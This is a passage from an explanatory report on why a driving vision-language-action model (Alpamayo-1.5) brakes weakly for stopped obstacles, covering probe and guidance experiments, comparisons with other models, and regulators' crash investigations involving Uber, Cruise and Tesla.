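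Ordinary tests rarely include such situations because human drivers don't often approach a stationary obstacle in their lane at speed. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in nuScenes where this happens. NVIDIA reports that, on 937 difficult recorded scenes, the best of the model's six paths was on average 1.11 metres from the recorded path. That average could be just as small if the model failed to brake for a stopped van.

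### Plans that follow the car's past speed

To find out what the plans depended on, the group took 273 moments from real recordings in which the car was moving at 4 metres per second or more and a stationary object was 8 to 45 metres ahead. They compared planned distance with the car's own speed and with the distance to the object, using a rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.645 for the car's speed and 0.009 for the distance to the object.

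A good driver might produce numbers like these. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for any of them. A policy that correctly ignored them would plan according to its speed and not their distance. The correlations therefore show that the model tends to continue at its current speed, but not that doing so was a mistake.

The next experiment removed or replaced one input at a time in 120 real clips and measured how far the average plan moved forwards or backwards. Removing the ego history moved the plan about ten times as far as blanking all the cameras. Replacing the model's written reasoning had the smallest effect. In another 120 clips with roadworks, dense pedestrian traffic or unusual vehicle behaviour, ego history still had about 12 times the effect of the cameras. The cameras had much more influence on steering.

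The model may use its cameras for braking more than the tenfold ratio suggests. Like the single-camera planner described earlier, it plans accelerations and needs a starting speed to turn them into positions. If removing the history also removed that speed, the planned positions would have shifted a lot even if the accelerations stayed the same. An error of 2 metres per second in the starting speed moves the end of a 6.4-second plan by 12.8 metres.

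*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* suggests that the images do matter to the plan as a whole. It estimated how much each part of Alpamayo-1.5 contributes to the accuracy of the model's path. In the late layers, the contributions came from the images, the text and the ego history together. Those estimates cover steering as well as speed, so the images could still have only a weak effect on braking.

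In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text, for example from stopping to driving on. After subtracting the effect of a harmless rewording, they found that the plan moved 14 to 19 per cent as far as it did when they blanked the cameras. Deleting the text had almost no effect. The text therefore has some influence on the plan, but less than the images. Cercola and colleagues found the same ranking.

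In *LaWanle*, a benchmark of turns at junctions, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that after the model wrote that it should stop, yield or follow, its plan kept the current speed, just as it did after text that told it to go. The opposite failure was also common. On one simulator, 202 of the model's 367 failed attempts at a turn ended with the car standing still. Both failures would fit a policy that tends to keep its current speed, like the inertia problem described earlier, but Gao and colleagues did not test that explanation.

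### Adding a penalty for passing the stopping point

A model might also fail to brake because its path generator can't produce a stop. To test this, Cercola and colleagues left every weight unchanged and added a correction while the model generated the path.

The generator refines random numbers into a path, as described earlier, using a method called *flow matching*. During training, it receives a recorded path mixed with random noise and learns the direction that leads from the noise to the path. When it drives, it follows that direction in ten small steps. The correction adds a term to each step:

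x_next = x + Δt · v(x) − η · ∇E(x)

Here x is the partly formed plan, v(x) is the direction the network gives, and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that grows as the plan becomes less safe, ∇E is the direction in which E grows fastest, and η sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting the last term moves the plan towards a lower penalty.

The main part of the penalty grows with the square of the distance that the plan travels past a safe stopping point:

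safe stopping distance = distance to the obstacle's centre − half the obstacle's length − front part of the car − buffer

Suppose a 4-metre-long obstacle is centred 20 metres ahead of the car's rear axle. If the car extends 4 metres in front of that axle and the buffer is 2 metres, the safe stopping distance is 20 − 2 − 4 − 2 = 12 metres. A plan that moves the car 18 metres overshoots by 6 metres, so the correction lowers the plan's accelerations. Smaller terms penalise speeding up, reversing and abrupt changes in acceleration.

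The group first supplied the obstacle's true distance and length, and kept the images, ego history, text and random starting numbers the same.

| Measure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Plans entering the footprint, first six sites | 58.1% | 14.5% |
| Plans entering the footprint, new sites | 65.0% | 6.0% |
| Plans shorter than 8 m, first six sites | 20.1% | 76.4% |
| Plans shorter than 8 m, new sites | 5.5% | 89.0% |
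| Closed-loop runs that hit the stopped vehicle, where braking was necessary | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

At the first six sites, all the remaining failures happened with the obstacle 8 metres away, where a long obstacle such as a truck left no room to stop. In the closed-loop runs, the car drove very cautiously and typically came no closer than about 18 metres to the stopped vehicle. The group left the guidance on throughout, so the model never had to determine when to use it.

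A strong enough correction could force almost any system to output a stop, so the success of guidance does not by itself prove that the generator could have produced one. However, the correction fades to zero towards the end of the process, and the network's final steps did not undo the braking. The model can also slow down without guidance. In one scene in *Language2Drive* (2026), Alpamayo-1.5 followed instructions both to pass a slow vehicle and to stay behind it, averaging 5.2 metres per second when passing and 1.8 when staying behind.

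Guidance also reversed which correlation was stronger in the 273 recorded moments, with planned distance now following the distance to the object (ρ = 0.678) much more closely than ego speed (ρ = 0.177). Most of those objects were parked cars that did not require braking, so this result shows that the penalty works as designed but does not show that the driving improved.

Two figures from these recordings conflict. Cercola and colleagues report that when the model received its normal inputs, only 2.5 per cent of its plans entered an object's footprint. They also report that all six unguided plans did so in 21.5 per cent of the scenes, which would mean that at least 21.5 per cent of the plans entered one. The counts may be based on different inputs or criteria, but they don't explain the difference. The CARLA results don't depend on either figure.

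### Where an error in distance did matter

An ordinary car has no simulator to supply true distances, so the group next tried to get the stopping point from the model's own activations. One probe detected whether there was an obstacle, and another estimated its distance. Both used *pooled* activations, meaning the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the activations across all parts of the forward image.

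At the new sites, the distance probe overestimated the distance to near obstacles and underestimated the distance to far ones. This is the pull towards the average described earlier for regression probes. The overestimates are the dangerous errors, because if the probe puts an obstacle 3 metres too far away, the stopping point also moves 3 metres forward, and the car may hit the obstacle even though the guidance is working.

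The group separately tried adding the telephoto camera and replacing the pooled probe with a small *attention* network. This network learns which parts of the image to weight most heavily, so it keeps the position information that pooling loses. The table shows the results at the new sites.

| Source of the stopping point | Mean distance error | Obstacles detected | Plans entering the footprint |
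|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, wide camera | 3.28 m | 55% | 28.6% |
| Pooled, wide and telephoto cameras | 2.43 m | 66% | 18.5% |
| Attention, wide camera | 2.21 m | 81% | 11.7% |
| True distance, guidance always on | none | not needed | 6.0% |

The attention network used the same activations from the wide camera as the first pooled probe, so the model had computed better distance information than that probe could extract. But more accurate distances can't account for the whole fall in failures from 28.6 to 11.7 per cent, because the attention network also detected many more obstacles.

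At the first six sites, adding the telephoto camera cut the mean distance error from 2.20 to 1.23 metres, but the failure rate rose from 13.4 to 16.1 per cent. The version without the camera had avoided more obstacles partly because it braked when it shouldn't, shortening its plans on an empty road by 4.63 metres.

These distance errors arose in the repair, not in the original model. Alpamayo-1.5's path generator can use the activations for each part of the image separately instead of the pooled values. The errors show what an engineer must get right to correct the braking, but they don't show what distance the model was using when it failed.

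Every probe still made errors for far obstacles. Cercola and colleagues suggest that this is because distant objects cover too little of the image. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the software shrinks each picture from 1,920 pixels wide to 576 before the network receives it, which supports their explanation.

### Probes that fail in another simulator

The probes also depended on image style. When the group applied the CARLA obstacle probe to NuRec's reconstructions of real roads, the probe could no longer distinguish runs with the hazard from runs without it. Retraining on NuRec images improved both detection and distance estimates, which suggests that the information was still in the activations.

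Even the retrained probe was better at distinguishing a vehicle from an empty road than a stopped vehicle from a moving one, so a system that used it to trigger guidance might brake for ordinary traffic.

The reasoning text gave limited help in deciding when to brake. In a separate set of scenes, combining it with a visual detector raised the share of hazards found from 71 to 87 per cent, but also raised false alarms from 11 to 18 per cent. Adding the text to the better obstacle probe used for guidance raised the share of hazards found by only 0.9 percentage points and false alarms by 16.7 points.

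### Senna and VaVAM

Cercola and colleagues also tested two other driving models. One of them, Senna, outputs a driving decision in words instead of a path. It chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of cases whether or not the obstacle was there, although it often mentioned the stopped vehicle in its description. As with Alpamayo-1.5, changing the car's own speed in the input changed how often it braked, while the obstacle made little difference.

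VaVAM plans a path from video and isn't given the car's own speed. On the recorded scenes, its plans entered obstacle footprints much less often than Alpamayo-1.5's. But in closed loop, the two models collided at the same rate on the same scenes, and VaVAM left the road in most runs. It tended to respond to obstacles by moving sideways, which the footprint measure can count as avoidance even when the path leaves the road.

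Another test of VaVAM shows that a speed error can improve a safety score. The group replaced the model's input video with one frame repeated several times, so the car appeared to be standing still. Footprint intrusion dropped to zero, but only because the planned paths were too short to reach the obstacle.

These comparisons show that weak braking for obstacles is not unique to Alpamayo-1.5. They can't establish a common cause, because the three models differ in their training data, cameras, inputs and outputs.

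### Weighing distance, speed and use

**Ego speed** is an unlikely cause. The model received a correct ego history in the CARLA tests, and its plans generally got longer as the car's speed rose. The study has no probe for ego speed, so it can't rule out that the network distorts it internally. But even a policy that underestimated its speed would brake clearly for an obstacle 12 metres away if it used the obstacle's distance properly.

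**Obstacle distance** is harder to rule out. The AUC of 0.998 shows that the activations distinguish an obstacle from an empty lane, but not that they distinguish 12 metres from 15. The attention network recovered distance to within about 2.2 metres, but it learned to do so from labelled examples, and the path generator may use a worse estimate or none. A small overestimate could explain why the car in some plans at 8 metres almost stopped but still touched the obstacle.

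It fits the closed-loop results less well. Suppose a car is travelling at 8 metres per second, 24 metres from an obstacle, and plans to stop 2 metres past it. The car would brake at 1.2 metres per second squared and slow by nearly 6 metres per second, reaching the obstacle at 2.2 metres per second. In the runs with the stopped vehicle, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by only about 2 metres per second compared with its normal run. The distance error would have to be much larger than 2 metres to cause such weak braking.

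The most serious alternative to a use failure is that the model may have misjudged the obstacle's speed and planned as if the stopped vehicle were still moving. This is plausible because the retrained probe had trouble with stopped and moving vehicles, and because Theodoridis and colleagues found that the model's text seldom described an inserted car as stationary.

An experiment by Cercola and colleagues is evidence against the explanation that the model brakes too little only because it takes the stopped vehicle to be moving. They placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to facing across it. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the plans became 0.41 metres longer. The plans should have become shorter if that explanation were right. The test is limited because turning the vehicle also changes the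 image, and plans at 8 metres are already so short that they cannot get much shorter.

Overall, the evidence favours a use failure. The activations contained clear evidence of the obstacle and the generator could produce a stop, but the plan responded too weakly. The case is stronger for the obstacle's presence than for its distance or motion. Cercola and colleagues treat the probe results as evidence that the information is available, not that the model uses it.

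The tests also limit any verdict because every hazard was synthetic, either rendered in CARLA or moved or stopped in a reconstruction. A limited literature search found no independent replication of the full diagnosis. The only citing paper it found was *ReactBench-AD*, in which Theodoridis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about pedestrians: the model's text usually mentions the need to slow down, but the path doesn't reflect it.

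Exaggerating the distance estimate inside the activations, as described earlier, would show whether the generator uses distance at all, but the study didn't include this edit.

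## What crash investigations and recalls record about distance and speed estimates

Some of the investigation reports, recall filings and regulators' letters that follow real crashes describe what the software had computed. A limited search in October 2026 found no public record that distinguishes a distance error from a speed error in a camera-only car. The most detailed record found comes from a car that also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

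### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Uber for a playback of the car's sensor data and used it to build a timeline of what the system had detected and predicted.

The table shows part of that timeline. The last two columns give approximate values, calculated from the NTSB's times and speeds, for the car's distance from the point of impact and the constant deceleration that would have stopped it there. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second.

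| Seconds before impact | Object classified as | Predicted path | Distance | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 110 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path | 80 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path | 50 m | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | 27 m | 7 m/s² |
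| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 21 m | 9 m/s² |

The system detected the woman early enough for a gentle stop but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions. According to the timeline, the object's velocity "cannot be determined" at 5.2 seconds, so the system predicted that the object would stay where it was. Whenever a classification lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

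The NTSB found that Uber's data on the car's motion agreed with data from Volvo's factory-installed modules, so the car's own speed was not the problem. The system also estimated the woman's position well enough to place her first outside the car's path and later in it, but it lacked her sideways speed. This is closest to the verdict that the speed was wrong, although the speed was the woman's rather than the car's.

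A second fault followed 1.2 seconds before impact. The system now predicted that she was in the car's path, but avoiding her required braking above its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car only gradually. As in a use failure, the prediction was correct but the command didn't follow it. However, the cause was a deliberate design rule rather than something a network had learned.

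With the full log, an engineer could run the replacement test described earlier by giving the planner the woman's true sideways speed and checking when it would brake. The published timeline isn't enough for that test because it lists classifications and predicted paths but not the estimated positions and speeds they were based on.

Two companies estimated what different software would have done. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which was inactive while Uber's system was driving, and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Both comparisons replace a whole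 system, so neither measures the effect of correcting one distance or speed estimate.

The crash also provides little evidence about how a camera-only policy would fail. In the video from the system's forward camera, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, long after the radar first detected her. A policy that received only this video might have failed to detect her in time, however accurately it estimated distance and speed.

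### Cruise's 2023 collision with a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's account in The Robot Report. Cruise updated the software two days later, The San Francisco Standard (2023) reported, and then filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The recall covered 300 vehicles, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023).

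Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) attributes the risk to inaccurate predictions of how articulated vehicles move. The form's cause field contains only "NR", but InsideEVs quotes a fuller explanation from the filing. The rear section of an articulated vehicle could completely hide the front section from the Cruise car. If the articulated vehicle then slowed, the software could wrongly treat the hidden front section as still moving forward and predict that the rear section would follow it.

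Driving software can mispredict another vehicle's motion even when it measures the distance correctly. Suppose a car is 15 metres behind a bus and both are travelling at 10 metres per second. The bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared, but the software predicts that it will keep its speed. If the car does not slow down, two seconds later the gap is 11 metres instead of the predicted 15, and the closing speed is 4 metres per second instead of zero.

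Cruise reached its explanation through its own investigation. Public accounts of the filing don't give the software's distance and speed estimates, so outsiders can't check whether the distance was right. Cruise's cars also carried lidar and radar, so this crash, like the one in Tempe, isn't evidence about estimates from cameras alone.

### Tesla's switch from radar to cameras

Tesla's cars are closer to the policies researchers have studied because the company stopped using radar. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it would remove the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras, under the name Tesla Vision. The date comes from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that retells a story from the website Electrek.

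Radar measures the distance and relative speed of a vehicle ahead. Without it, the software has to estimate both from images. By dropping radar, Tesla in effect claimed that its camera-based estimates were good enough, but the announcement is not independent evidence of their accuracy. 快科技 also reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later wrote in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. At the time, he said that no satisfactory radar was available.

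### The investigation of unexpected braking

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, often called "phantom braking". The investigation covered 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists no crashes and about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver could see no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road.

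Such braking could happen because the software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle or places a vehicle from the next lane in the car's own lane. The software might also correctly detect a distant vehicle but underestimate its distance or overestimate the closing speed. NHTSA doesn't say which of these happened, only that some patterns in Tesla's complaint and field data aligned with the switch to cameras in mid-2021.

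That timing is weak evidence that removing radar caused the braking, and it doesn't help distinguish errors in distance from errors in speed. NHTSA also found that complaints rose and fell with publicity, including news coverage of its investigation. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

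In *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), sent during the investigation, NHTSA had asked Tesla for more detail, including the car's speed before and after each braking event, the average deceleration and the "target detected". It also requested decelerations and speeds for 148 clips already identified as false-positive slowdowns. Knowing the target could show whether the software had reacted to a real vehicle. However, NHTSA didn't request the target's estimated distance or relative speed, so even complete answers might not have shown which estimate was wrong.

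NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla, citing the low hazard to drivers. It added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### The investigation of crashes in reduced visibility

A second investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns crashes that occurred in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust while Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software was engaged. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires driver supervision. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage of investigation. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

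The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when its cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The review of Tesla's responses found more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

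Crashes in which the software never detected the vehicle are consistent with a wrong or missing distance estimate. If the software detected the vehicle and then lost track of it, its distance estimate may have been correct a moment earlier, or it may have lost track because its estimates were already wrong. NHTSA doesn't report how many crashes belong to each group or publish any estimates from the seconds before impact.

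The findings rest largely on material that Tesla supplied. Tesla concluded that a later update to the warning system might have affected three of the nine crashes. It also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

The next request to Tesla came closer to treating distance and speed separately. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, the regulator asked for three measures of performance in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare:

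- the maximum distance at which the system detects an object
- the maximum distance at which it classifies an object
- the accuracy with which it measures relative velocity

Detection range is separate from the accuracy of distance estimates. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second in fog first detects a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead. Even if its estimate of 60 metres is exactly right, it has to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared to stop in time. A short detection range and a wrong distance estimate can both lead to late braking, but they have different remedies. NHTSA's list includes the accuracy of relative velocity but has no matching item for distance.

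These measures would also describe the system's general performance, not what it estimated before a particular crash. For individual crashes, NHTSA asked for vehicle logs, annotated video, drawings of the planned path and any other data on how the system detected and responded to objects. If those logs contain the estimated distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, an engineer could compare the estimates with a reconstruction of the crash.

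NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it believes is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limitations of relying on cameras alone. The title is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the concern was about detecting vehicles or estimating their distance or speed. NHTSA separately requested any tests in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 switch. Tests that ran radar and cameras on the same drives would be especially useful, because the camera estimates could be checked against the radar readings.

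Tesla's answer on detection distances and velocity accuracy was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight other answers, including those on individual crashes and the radar document, to 23 September. A limited search found no public copy of any of the answers. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, so the figures may never become public.

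An earlier NHTSA investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, focused on drivers. NHTSA attributed avoidable crashes to foreseeable misuse and concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances. These findings don't show whether the software estimated distance or speed correctly.

### What recording rules require

A standard crash recorder doesn't have to store the logs that could settle these questions. In the United States, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations lists the data that an event data recorder must keep if a car has one. These data mainly describe the car and its occupants, and include the car's speed, throttle and brake use, change in speed during the crash, and seat belt use. UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a log of events such as activation of the system, requests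 for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvres.

Neither set of requirements includes the software's estimates of another vehicle's distance or speed. Rules in other countries may go further, and manufacturers can choose to record more. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB's timeline of classifications and predictions came from Uber's own development log. Volvo's factory modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and the driver-assistance module recorded nothing about its functions, which were switched off.

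In October 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. A record of speed and brake use could show whether the car slowed before impact. Investigators would need the software's estimates to find out whether it missed the patrol car, overestimated its distance or took it to be moving.
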